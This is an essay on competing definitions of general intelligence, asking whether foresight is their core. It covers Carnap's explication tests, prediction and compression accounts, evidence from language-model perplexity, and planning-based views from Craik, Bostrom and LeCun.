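# Is foresight the core of intelligence? Competing definitions of general intelligence

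## What a definition of intelligence is for, and the terms it needs

Intelligence is the capacity, or set of capacities, that people use to reason, learn, solve problems and cope with unfamiliar situations. Psychologists have tested it in people since Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905. Animal behaviour researchers look for it in rats and apes, and computer scientists try to build it. None of these fields has an agreed definition. One long-standing idea puts foresight at the centre, so that being intelligent means working out what one's actions will lead to and choosing accordingly. Rival definitions start from learning, success at goals or a broad range of mental skills, and most of them never mention the future. Whether foresight is the core of intelligence therefore depends partly on how the word is defined and partly on facts about how people, animals and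 machines come to act well, and these two issues are easy to confuse.

### One word for people, animals and machines

Comparing one person's intelligence with another's takes little theory. Most people in a reference group can sit the same kind of test, and an IQ score gives a person's standing relative to that group's average, which is set at 100. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) seeks a measure that would also cover dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and finds human tests a poor starting point. Memory and arithmetic tasks, once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer. Animals are hard to test because their senses differ from ours and they can't be told the goal of a test. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses. Legg and Hutter also note that if success meant survival or number of offspring,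 bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

Without a definition, people fall back on examples, which go out of date. Chess served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered less as a measure of intelligence, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts. Defining artificial intelligence as the ability of machines to do what normally takes human intelligence doesn't help either. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, call that definition circular because it leaves human intelligence undefined. They want psychologists and computer scientists to share a vocabulary so that work in one field can bear on the other. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing when comparing two AI systems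 as when comparing two people.

### Carnap's four tests

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar problem with the word "probability" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a sharper one. He thought we should ask whether a proposed replacement is satisfactory, and more satisfactory than its competitors, rather than whether it is right or wrong, because the everyday concept is too vague to settle that. He gave four tests for a satisfactory replacement. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of these tests to definitions of AI, and Chen, who credits Wang, applies them to intelligence in general.

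*Similarity to ordinary use* requires the new concept to be usable in most cases where people used the old one. The two can still differ considerably. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, against common usage, because a narrower concept of fish served biology better. Chen's example of a definition that fails this requirement is intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres.

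*Exactness* requires clear rules for using a term. Chen faults a dictionary entry that defines intelligence through "understand" and "learn well". The first term is as obscure as intelligence itself, and the second may mean one thing for a person and another for a machine. "Memory" has the second problem too, since one can add memory to a computer or fill it up, but neither expression applies to people.

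*Fruitfulness* means being useful for stating general laws. The standard example is temperature, a measured quantity that appears in many laws of physics. Chen adds two practical checks: whether researchers have the resources to run the test a definition requires, and whether a better score goes with better performance outside the test. IQ puzzles would pass the first check but might well fail the second for an AI system built specially to solve them.

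*Simplicity* comes last. It decides between concepts that do about equally well on the other three.

A definition can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. His definition is reasonably exact and has been fruitful in the study of people, but it leaves out infants, dogs and anyone else who cannot take the tests. Because each criterion is a matter of degree, no calculation can pick the best definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* concludes from this that an explication can be better or worse for a purpose but never "correct".

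Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that Carnap's procedure changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language. The same dispute now arises over definitions of intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) responds to the complaint that its formula merely redefines the word by saying that there is no consensus definition to depart from. This only partly answers the complaint, because ordinary use may be too loose to pick out one definition but is firm enough to exclude some, such as sprinting speed. The similarity test exists to rule out such definitions, and a definition of intelligence as foresight has to pass it too.

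### How often definitions mention planning

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The word "plan" occurs in three of them, and "predict" and "future" occur in none. By contrast, 12 of the 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups mention learning, and 9 of the 18 from AI researchers use the word "goal".

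One of the three definitions that mention planning comes from the psychologist J. P. Das, who defined intelligence as the ability "to plan and structure one's behavior with an end in view". Another is from a public statement by 52 professors. The third is from Wikipedia's entry in October 2006. It lists reasoning, planning, solving problems and thinking abstractly in the same order as the professors' statement, so it is hardly an independent source.

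Researchers still cite the professors' statement as the nearest thing to a consensus. Gottfredson drafted it, under the title *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994), during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book on IQ and American society, and published it in the Wall Street Journal. She invited 131 academics to sign, of whom 100 replied by the deadline and 52 signed. Seven of those who declined said that the text did not represent the mainstream, and four disputed the concept of general intelligence. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, "among other things": reasoning, planning, problem solving, abstract thought, a grasp of complex ideas, speed in learning and the capacity to learn from experience. Planning is one of seven abilities on this open-ended list, and the wording does not rank it above the others. Gignac and Szodorai complain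 that such a definition only lists examples, with no principle for deciding what belongs on the list.

However, counting words will understate the case for foresight. L. L. Thurstone's entry in the collection describes planning without naming it, as holding back an instinctive response and revising it in the light of "imaginally experienced trial and error". Definitions in terms of goals may also presuppose planning, if reaching goals requires looking ahead. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium, Edward Thorndike thought that psychologists would mostly agree on which intelligent acts are responses to something directly sensed and which are matters of planning. He also warned against drawing a sharp line between the two, since behaviour "shows all sorts of intermediate forms".

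Other definitions leave no evident room for planning. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) proposes that intelligence is the ability to produce further examples of a concept after being given some. By this definition, a system that produces convincing pictures in the style of a film studio is intelligent with respect to that style, whether or not it considers what will happen next. The collection therefore suggests that planning is a recognised part of what people mean by intelligence, but that few people define intelligence by it.

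### The basic terms

A definition of intelligence needs terms that apply equally well to a person, a rat and a program. Legg and Hutter take theirs from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, described by how it responds to each action. A *reward* is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. A *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed and from its goal, if it is given one.

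In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the money. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout make up the environment. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. A policy describes only what an agent does, not how it decides, so the player has the same policy whether they worked out the odds or simply like the number.

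*Prediction* is assigning probabilities to what will be observed next or later. A *world model* is information that can be used to predict how the environment will respond to an action. *Planning* is choosing an action by comparing the predicted consequences of several courses of action. Here, *foresight* means modelling future consequences and using them to guide present choices, which requires both prediction and planning. A weather program that forecasts rain but makes no decisions has prediction without foresight. A choice is *model-based* when the agent consults an explicit world model, and *model-free* when the agent relies on learned values or habits without one.

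### Two paths

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. Path A gives a reward of 1 now, and path B gives a reward of 3 after two steps. Which is better depends on how much the agent cares about delay. This is usually expressed as a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of waiting. Path A is worth 1 whatever γ is, and path B is worth 3 × γ².

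With γ = 0.9, B is worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, and the agent should take it. With γ = 0.5, B is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and A is better. The two tie when γ² = 1/3, or γ ≈ 0.58.

The *planning horizon*, by contrast, is how many steps ahead the agent considers when it chooses. Discounting puts a soft limit on it. Legg and Hutter give the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 2 steps for 0.5. The limit is soft because, at 0.9, a reward ten steps away still keeps about 35% of its weight. But an agent can also look less far ahead than its discount factor would warrant. If it looks only one step ahead, it finds a reward of 1 on path A and nothing on path B, so it takes A even with γ = 0.9, although B is worth more than twice as much by its own weighting.

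So an agent that takes A may be short-sighted, or it may have used foresight by looking two steps ahead and still preferred the quick payoff because it puts little weight on later rewards.

Choosing B is no better as evidence. A planner takes B because it predicts both payoffs and compares them. An agent that acts from habit takes B because it has walked both paths many times and learned a value of 2.43 for B and 1 for the other path. At the fork it picks the larger number without predicting what lies along the way. An agent that tosses a coin takes B half the time. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player can survive through what they call "dumb luck". A questioner offers the player twenty $10 notes, one by one, and hands over each note if the player says yes. Unknown to the player, saying yes in the thirteenth round means being shot. Any sensible person has learned by then to say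 yes, but someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live.

We can learn more about an agent by changing the payoffs than by observing a single choice. Suppose the reward on path B drops from 3 to 1, so that with γ = 0.9 it is worth only 0.81, and a sign at the fork announces the change. A planner that can read the sign switches to A at once. If the habitual agent ignores the sign and after each trip moves its stored value a tenth of the way towards what it has just experienced, it will take path B 21 more times before that value falls below 1.

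Even this does not prove foresight, because an agent with long practice at forks with signs could have learned to obey them out of habit, and it would switch as promptly as the planner. A stored rule could reproduce any finite record of choices, so behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, although well-designed changes can make foresight a much more or less likely explanation. The natural next step is to examine what the system computes internally. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* calls that project worthwhile, but adds that it achieves nothing without a clear concept of what one is looking for.

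### Three separate questions

The argument over foresight tends to confuse whether planning is important in practice with whether it is part of what "intelligence" means. Legg and Hutter separate these questions in their comment on the 52 professors. They agree that a person who could not plan would do worse in many environments, but they base their own definition on success across many environments and leave planning out. They regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as planning, and allow that other abilities, some of which humans may lack, could produce the same effect.

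The question of *meaning* is whether a good definition of intelligence should mention foresight, which we judge by Carnap's tests. The question of *necessity* is whether an agent could be competent across a wide range of tasks without modelling consequences. Answering it requires theorems about agents and evidence from inside trained systems, because no definition can settle it. The question of *measurement* is whether a test of foresight ranks people, animals or machines in the order of their intelligence. The test could work even if foresight were neither part of the meaning nor strictly necessary, as long as more intelligent agents usually had more foresight. It could fail even if foresight were necessary, because all competent agents might have it to the same degree.

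The later sections answer these questions separately, beginning with meaning and the definition that comes closest to foresight, intelligence as accurate prediction.

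## Intelligence as accurate prediction

The simplest definition of this kind ranks systems by how accurately they predict what they will observe. It is attractive because almost any knowledge helps to predict something. Somebody who understands physics, grammar or a friend's temper will correctly predict things that others get wrong, so a broad enough test of prediction would measure much of what people call understanding. The definition also suits comparisons between people and machines, because anyone can check either's predictions against what happened.

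Chen also argues that prediction explains how an agent reaches goals or adapts to its environment, which definitions of intelligence based on those abilities leave open. In Chen's example, someone sets out for school expecting a 30-minute walk, finds after 20 minutes that they are only halfway, and starts to run. They had a model of the journey, noticed that it was wrong and corrected it in time. Chen also reports an argument from David Gamez, who has proposed a measure of predictive intelligence. Raven's matrices, a puzzle test whose scores correlate closely with general intelligence, requires the test-taker to complete a series of shapes, so Gamez expects better predictors to have higher IQs. But completing the series is prediction only in a loose sense, because the missing shape is not a future event.

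### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the early 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. Its only assumption is that some computer program generates the data. The procedure, now known as *Solomonoff induction*, has four steps:

1. Choose a reference computer and take every program it can run, each written as a string of 0s and 1s. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights in step 3 from adding up to more than 1.
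2. Discard the programs whose output does not begin with the data observed so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.
4. For each possible next symbol, add up the weights of the programs that print it next, and divide by the total weight of the remaining programs. The result is the probability of that symbol.

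In symbols, M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. The probability that the symbol a follows x is M(xa)/M(x).

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only three programs fit them. A 5-bit program prints 01 over and over. Two 8-bit programs print 0101 and then change, one to endless 0s and the other to endless 1s. Their weights are 1/32, 1/256 and 1/256, a ratio of 8 : 1 : 1. The repeating program and the one that changes to 0s both print 0 next, so 0 has a probability of 9/10 and 1 has a probability of 1/10. If a 1 appears, only the program that changes to 1s still fits the data, and the predictor then forecasts 1s forever. With a real reference computer, infinitely many programs would still fit, so the forecasts would shift less abruptly.

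### Prediction as compression

A good predictor can also shorten a message. If it gave an event probability p, recording that the event happened takes −log₂ p bits. An event with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. In the example above, the expected 0 takes 0.15 bits and the unexpected 1 takes 3.32. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, uses the standard name for this number of bits, *surprisal*.

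*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation for language models with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Encoding these words takes 2, 1 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. The probability of all three together is 1/64, or 2^−6. Arithmetic coding turns this into a file by giving every possible message its own slice of the line from 0 to 1, whose width equals the message's probability. It takes about six binary digits to point to a slice 1/64 wide. A receiver with the same model can recover the words from the digits. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/2 would save 2 bits.

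If the 5-bit program generates the data, step 2 never removes it, so the total weight never drops below 1/32. Solomonoff's predictor is therefore guaranteed to have at most 5 bits of surprise over the whole sequence, however long it is. Most of the surprise has to come early, because little of the 5 bits is left afterwards. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is the data's *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the limit on how far anyone can compress them.

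Nobody can run the full procedure, because no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for an hour will ever print the right data. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer, although that choice matters less as the data accumulates. The predictor takes no actions. Marcus Hutter later added rewards and a search over actions to make an idealised agent, AIXI.

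Practical compressors use neural networks instead. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million, or about 0.84 bits for each byte of text. That total includes the decoder and the trained weights, much as Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program. The network starts from a small trained core of 4.33 million bytes and keeps learning as it compresses the text. The decoder repeats the same learning, so the file doesn't need to contain the finished network. The result came second on a compression benchmark more than 20 years old, but it would be odd to call the program more intelligent than a chatbot just because the chatbot's weights would take up far more space than they saved. A definition of general intelligence has to require prediction across many kinds of data and specify whether the predictor's size counts against it.

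### Predictive brains

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned brain researcher, put prediction at the centre of human intelligence in *On Intelligence* (2004). He argued that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what will come next. If someone secretly moved the handle of your front door by an inch, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even if you weren't thinking about the handle, because your brain had predicted where your hand would meet it. Hawkins would measure intelligence by how well a system remembers and predicts such patterns, including those in language, mathematics and social life. He considered behaviour only evidence of intelligence, since a person lying still in the dark can be thinking intelligently.

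Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, makes a broader claim in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He traces prediction back to the simplest living things, which have to anticipate the conditions they need to stay alive, and treats the abilities of language models as evidence that prediction can produce general intelligence. But his definition requires an intelligent system to influence its own future as well as model and predict it. Someone who foresees a flood and stays put has predicted the future without influencing it, so Agüera y Arcas comes closer than Hawkins to defining intelligence in terms of foresight.

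### From prediction to planning in active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of *active inference* explains how prediction and action might serve a single purpose. An agent has beliefs about the hidden causes of what it senses, and it tries to keep its observations unsurprising. If you expect a warm room and feel a draught, you can change your mind about the room or get up and shut the window. Friston covers both responses with one quantity, called free energy:

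F = −log p(o) + D

The first term is the surprisal of an observation o under the agent's model. D is the gap between what the agent currently believes about the hidden causes and what it ought to believe after seeing o, and it is never negative. The agent can reduce D by revising its beliefs, while an action such as shutting the window brings new observations with lower surprisal.

This formula deals with observations the agent has already made. For choosing what to do next, the theory uses *expected free energy*, G, which the agent works out for each course of action:

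G = expected surprisal of the outcomes, given what the agent prefers − expected information gain

The agent favours the course of action with the lowest G. For example, a diner might be choosing between their usual restaurant and a new one. Active inference writes preferences as probabilities, say 0.9 for a good meal and 0.1 for a bad one, so a good meal adds 0.15 bits to G and a bad one adds 3.32. The usual restaurant is good 60% of the time and the diner has nothing left to learn about it, so its G is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 3.32 = 1.42. The new restaurant is either always good or always bad, and the diner thinks the two equally likely. A meal there adds 1.74 bits on average, but one visit will show which kind of restaurant it is. Subtracting that 1 bit of information leaves a G of 0.74, so the diner tries the new place.

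This is planning in the ordinary sense. The diner predicts the results of two actions, compares them and picks one, and the second term gives a reason to explore. But the theory produces this behavior by treating wants as predictions. The 0.9 is written as a probability, but it represents how much the diner wants a good meal. It is wrong as a forecast, because the diner's own model gives the new restaurant an even chance of being good.

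Critics made the same point with the "dark-room problem". An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston's answer is that animals expect to be fed, warm and active, so an empty room would soon surprise them. This answer works only because those expectations include what the animal needs. In this account, prediction becomes planning once the agent has preferences and uses them to compare courses of action.

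### What language models show

Language models are the largest test so far of whether better prediction brings wider ability. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its *loss* is the average surprisal per token. Raschka explains that this is also its log-perplexity when natural logarithms are used. The model in the chocolate example has an average surprisal of 2 bits, or 1.39 in natural-log units. Its perplexity is therefore 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words.

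An early comparison appeared to strongly support the predictive view. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) tested about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Average scores rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed fresh text, with a correlation of about 0.95. Those results date from a time when most progress still came from pretraining.

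OpenAI's chief scientist makes a similar case with internal data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and says that the many other methods in modern AI mostly make use of the intelligence this produces. He proposes perplexity as a common measure for AI developers, and in November 2026 he published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same body of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training.

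*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. The cause is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the default explanation should be an ordinary one, that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and then applied two years of accumulated research at once.

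The slow years before the break are harder for the predictive view to explain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of the progress to later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before answering. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it leaves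 out this second stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much models improve in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights and related their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to their pretraining perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A little over half of the overall pace therefore came without better prediction of text, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other material. Ivanov also gives a counterexample to defining intelligence as low perplexity, which is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Because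 it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur in text, its perplexity is infinite no matter how capable it is.

A defender of prediction could fairly answer most of this by pointing out that the figures measure how well a model predicted text before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, o3 may have become better at predicting which line of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. If so, text loss is a poor measure of prediction, and prediction could still be what matters. But the improvement would then be in predicting whether the model's own steps will reach a goal. The evidence supports a large role for prediction in producing general ability, but it doesn't support ranking systems by how well they predict text.

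### A forecaster that does nothing

On a purely predictive definition, two people who foresee rain are equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella, as Chen points out. Programs that forecast weather or earthquakes would count as intelligent too, which most people would deny, so the definition fits ordinary use poorly on this point. It does much better on Carnap's other tests, because predictive accuracy can be measured exactly in bits and forecasts are easy to check.

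Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that prediction alone is not enough for intelligence because it does not supply values. A purely predictive model captures which symbols tend to go together, but does not rank any of them as better or worse. They therefore treat prediction as one of four parts of intelligence, alongside motivation, an understanding of causes and learning from experience.

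One could accept that a system can be intelligent without being able to act on its predictions, as Hawkins comes close to doing. A paralysed physicist, for example, still seems intelligent. But she would presumably act sensibly if she recovered, whereas a weather program has no such unused ability. The program also predicts only the weather, so it would score badly on any broad test of prediction.

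A forecaster that can answer any question, including what would happen if you took a given action, seems easy to turn into a planner. You ask it about each possible action and take the one with the best predicted result. On this view, prediction is the hard part of intelligence, and choosing an action is a simple step added at the end.

That argument has two gaps. First, with 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible courses of action, too many to ask about one by one, so finding the few worth considering is itself a hard problem. Second, a forecaster can make accurate predictions without knowing causes. Someone who watches a barometer for years can predict storms from it very well, but pushing the needle down won't bring rain. A forecaster that has only watched may never have had to distinguish causes from signs. Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent learns causes by acting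 and seeing what changes. A planner needs a model of how the world responds to its actions, and a good record of passive forecasts doesn't guarantee one.

### Predicting people and predicting the world

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a related objection to language models in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that the models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. In his view, they have no goal that involves changing the world, and because they make no prediction about what will follow their output, they can't learn from unexpected results. Sutton doesn't object to prediction itself, and he counts a model of the consequences of one's actions as part of an intelligent agent.

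*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) uses a model's prediction loss to estimate how much text a judge needs to tell the model from a person. An ideal judge reads a human text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token shifts the judge's log-odds towards the truth, on average by the difference between the model's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on human text. If the difference is 0.01 in natural-log units, the judge needs about 230 tokens to reach odds of ten to one. Halving the difference doubles the number of tokens needed. A model that reached the lowest possible loss would be indistinguishable from the people it had learned from, which would be a remarkable achievement but, as Sutton would point out, still an imitation.

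Words and the world are less separate than the objection suggests, because people write down what happens. The next number in a table of laboratory results depends on the outcome of an experiment. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Someone can pick the primes 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633 = 89 × 97" without factoring anything, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to be sure of what follows the equals sign. So predicting human text can require more than human ability. This doesn't show how much of that ability a model actually acquires, and no model will learn to factor very large numbers just by reading them.

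Reinforcement learning is a more direct answer to Sutton. A model that writes a program, runs it and earns a reward when it works is learning from what happened, so his description fits the pretraining of current systems far better than the finished models. Anyone who gives this answer also concedes something to Sutton, since it relies on giving the model goals and consequences that pretraining lacked. His demand that an agent keep learning throughout its life is harder to meet, because most language models keep the same weights after release.

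### Chen's repair

Chen responds to the umbrella problem by changing the definition. The *Extended Predictive Hypothesis* defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Suppose two people both expect a good olive harvest. One waits to buy oil until the price drops. The other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out when everybody needs one. They made the same forecast, but the second benefited more from it and so counts as more intelligent.

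Chen calls this second ability *gainability* and divides it into thinking of available actions and judging how good the resulting situations would be. A student who finds ten solutions to a problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who finds two, so creativity is part of the definition. Prediction also has two forms. *Spontaneous prediction* needs no outside trigger. It uses knowledge and reasoning to simulate what might happen, and revises the probabilities as new information arrives. *Reactive prediction* is the fast kind that makes you jump out of the way of a truck. It relies on recognising a pattern and gives a single answer with no time for revision.

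Some supporters of the predictive view would leave benefit out of the definition of intelligence. Chen reports that Tjøstheim and Stephens (2022) reject it, largely because it depends on the observer. Whether an animal looks clever or foolish for licking its wound, for example, depends on whether the observer thinks licking heals or infects. Chen replies that everyday judgements of intelligence already depend on beliefs and desires. The proposed test would measure prediction and benefit separately. A laundry robot, for instance, would forecast when the weather will be good for drying, and the testers would then check how wet the clothes were at the end.

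Chen's definition requires accurate prediction, which is hard to reconcile with Chen's claim that someone who predicts badly but thinks of many possible actions would still be highly intelligent. Benefit also depends on luck, since a hailstorm would have made the press owner seem less intelligent. Chen concludes that today's AI agents are not yet intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction and gainability. This conclusion fits an image classifier much better than a system that compares several approaches to a task before starting it.

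Most of this definition describes planning. To plan is to think of possible actions, simulate and judge their results, and act on the best one, and Chen says that an intelligent subject predicts the consequences of an action and chooses the one that leads to a better state. Only reactive prediction isn't planning. The person dodging the truck compares nothing, and neither does the habitual agent that takes the better of two paths because it has stored a higher value for it. Reinforcement learning researchers call that stored value a prediction of reward, but the agent needs no idea of what lies along the path. An agent can therefore be intelligent without foresight if reactive prediction is enough for intelligence, and if it isn't enough, Chen has defined intelligence as planning.

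## Intelligence as planning and steering the future

Most of Chen's definition describes planning, so it may be simpler to define intelligence as foresight in the service of goals. Several influential accounts come close to this definition, but they disagree about whether the planning has to happen inside the agent or whether the agent only has to achieve its goals reliably.

### Small-scale models

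The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that thinking works by imitation. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold a train can represent the situation in numbers, calculate a result, and translate it back into a claim about the bridge. The answer is much the same as the engineer would get by building the bridge and sending a train over it, but calculating costs far less. Craik thought that the brain does the same thing with patterns of nerve activity instead of numbers.

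He used "model" to mean any physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, at least in the respects that matter. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is a machine of pulleys and levers. It combines oscillations much as the tide does, so it can predict the height of the water even though it looks nothing like the sea.

The tide predictor also shows, as Craik pointed out, that minds aren't the only things that can predict. But an animal or a person has a small-scale model of the world "and of its own possible actions", which it can use to try out alternatives, choose the best one and react to a danger before it arrives. The tide predictor can calculate tomorrow's high water, but it has no setting for actions, so it doesn't help anyone decide where to build a sea wall.

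Craik offered this as a hypothesis about how thought works, and he did not define intelligence by it. Later writers did.

### Means and ends

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working back from a goal to the steps that would achieve it. For example, to be in Rome by noon you need a morning flight, and to catch that flight you need to find your passport tonight.

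This definition doesn't specify which ends are worth having. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows that such a machine might not be fully rational, if rationality includes wanting sensible things. He prefers the narrower concept because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, so his case for it rests mainly on what Carnap called fruitfulness.

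### Predicting and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn another kind of energy into motion. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares count anything that predicts and steers as intelligent, whatever it is made of.

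Judging how well someone steers, unlike judging how well they predict, requires knowing their goals. Good predictors come to agree with one another because there is only one world to predict, but two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. The same outcome can also be a success for one person and a failure for another, as when someone who likes pineapple and someone who hates it each end up with a pineapple pizza.

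Yudkowsky and Soares support this division with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as if it assigned each outcome a probability and a numerical value. In their version of Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Suppose it later refuses to pay a rabbit a tiny fee to fetch them. If the fox wanted the grapes, it should have paid, and if it didn't, it wasted energy jumping.

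The words "as if" are needed because the theorem concerns an agent's choices and does not show that the agent calculates anything. An agent that takes the better of two paths out of habit makes the same choice as a planner and steers equally well. Bostrom's definition names planning, so it requires foresight. The definition of intelligence as predicting and steering requires foresight only if nothing can steer well across many situations without looking ahead. There are now theorems on that question.

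Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that markets predict and steer too, so they would count as intelligent. The supplement accepts part of this and gives the stock market as an example of a good predictor in a narrow field. The engine comparison makes that consistent, but in ordinary usage few people would call a market intelligent except as a figure of speech.

Reason also disputes the supplement's claim that very good prediction requires steering. The supplement argues that predicting the physical world well requires experiments, and that while building the apparatus you may find you need stronger magnets and have to change your plans. Reason replies that this shows only that a system unable to experiment will miss some predictions. A weather model that can run experiments still doesn't control the weather. The reply is right that prediction and steering remain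 distinct, but it doesn't refute the point that the best predictor would probably need both.

### LeCun's loop

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned an idea much like Craik's into a design for a machine. The position paper by LeCun (2022) builds it around a world model that the agent can adapt to the task at hand. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules. One of them, the configurator, sets up the others for each task, and another is a short-term memory. The remaining four run a loop, which course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) also set out:

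1. *Perceive.* The perception module estimates the present state of the world.
2. *Propose.* The actor suggests a sequence of actions.
3. *Predict.* The world model works out which states would follow.
4. *Score.* The cost module estimates how bad those states would be. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, never changes and measures something like discomfort. The other part, the critic, learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on.
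5. *Revise.* The actor changes the sequence to lower the total cost, and steps 3 and 4 run again.
6. *Act.* The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, looks at what happened and starts over.

Because every module is differentiable, the agent can calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to its actions would lower the cost. Replanning after each step keeps errors in the model from piling up. A robot carrying a cup across a room might plan ten steps, take one, find that the floor is wet and plan again.

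The design can also act without foresight. In talk slides, LeCun (2022) describes a "Mode-1" cycle, in which a policy module goes straight from perception to action. He proposes that an agent that has planned a task many times can train this module to produce the same actions directly, as a learner driver eventually stops thinking about the gears. An expert might therefore act without foresight, using a skill first developed through planning.

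### Looking further ahead

When a planner looks many small steps ahead, its prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows rapidly. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) addresses these problems by stacking several world models. Each model predicts an abstract summary of the next state rather than its pixels, and each level's steps cover twice as much time as those of the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. The first state on that route becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to individual movements.

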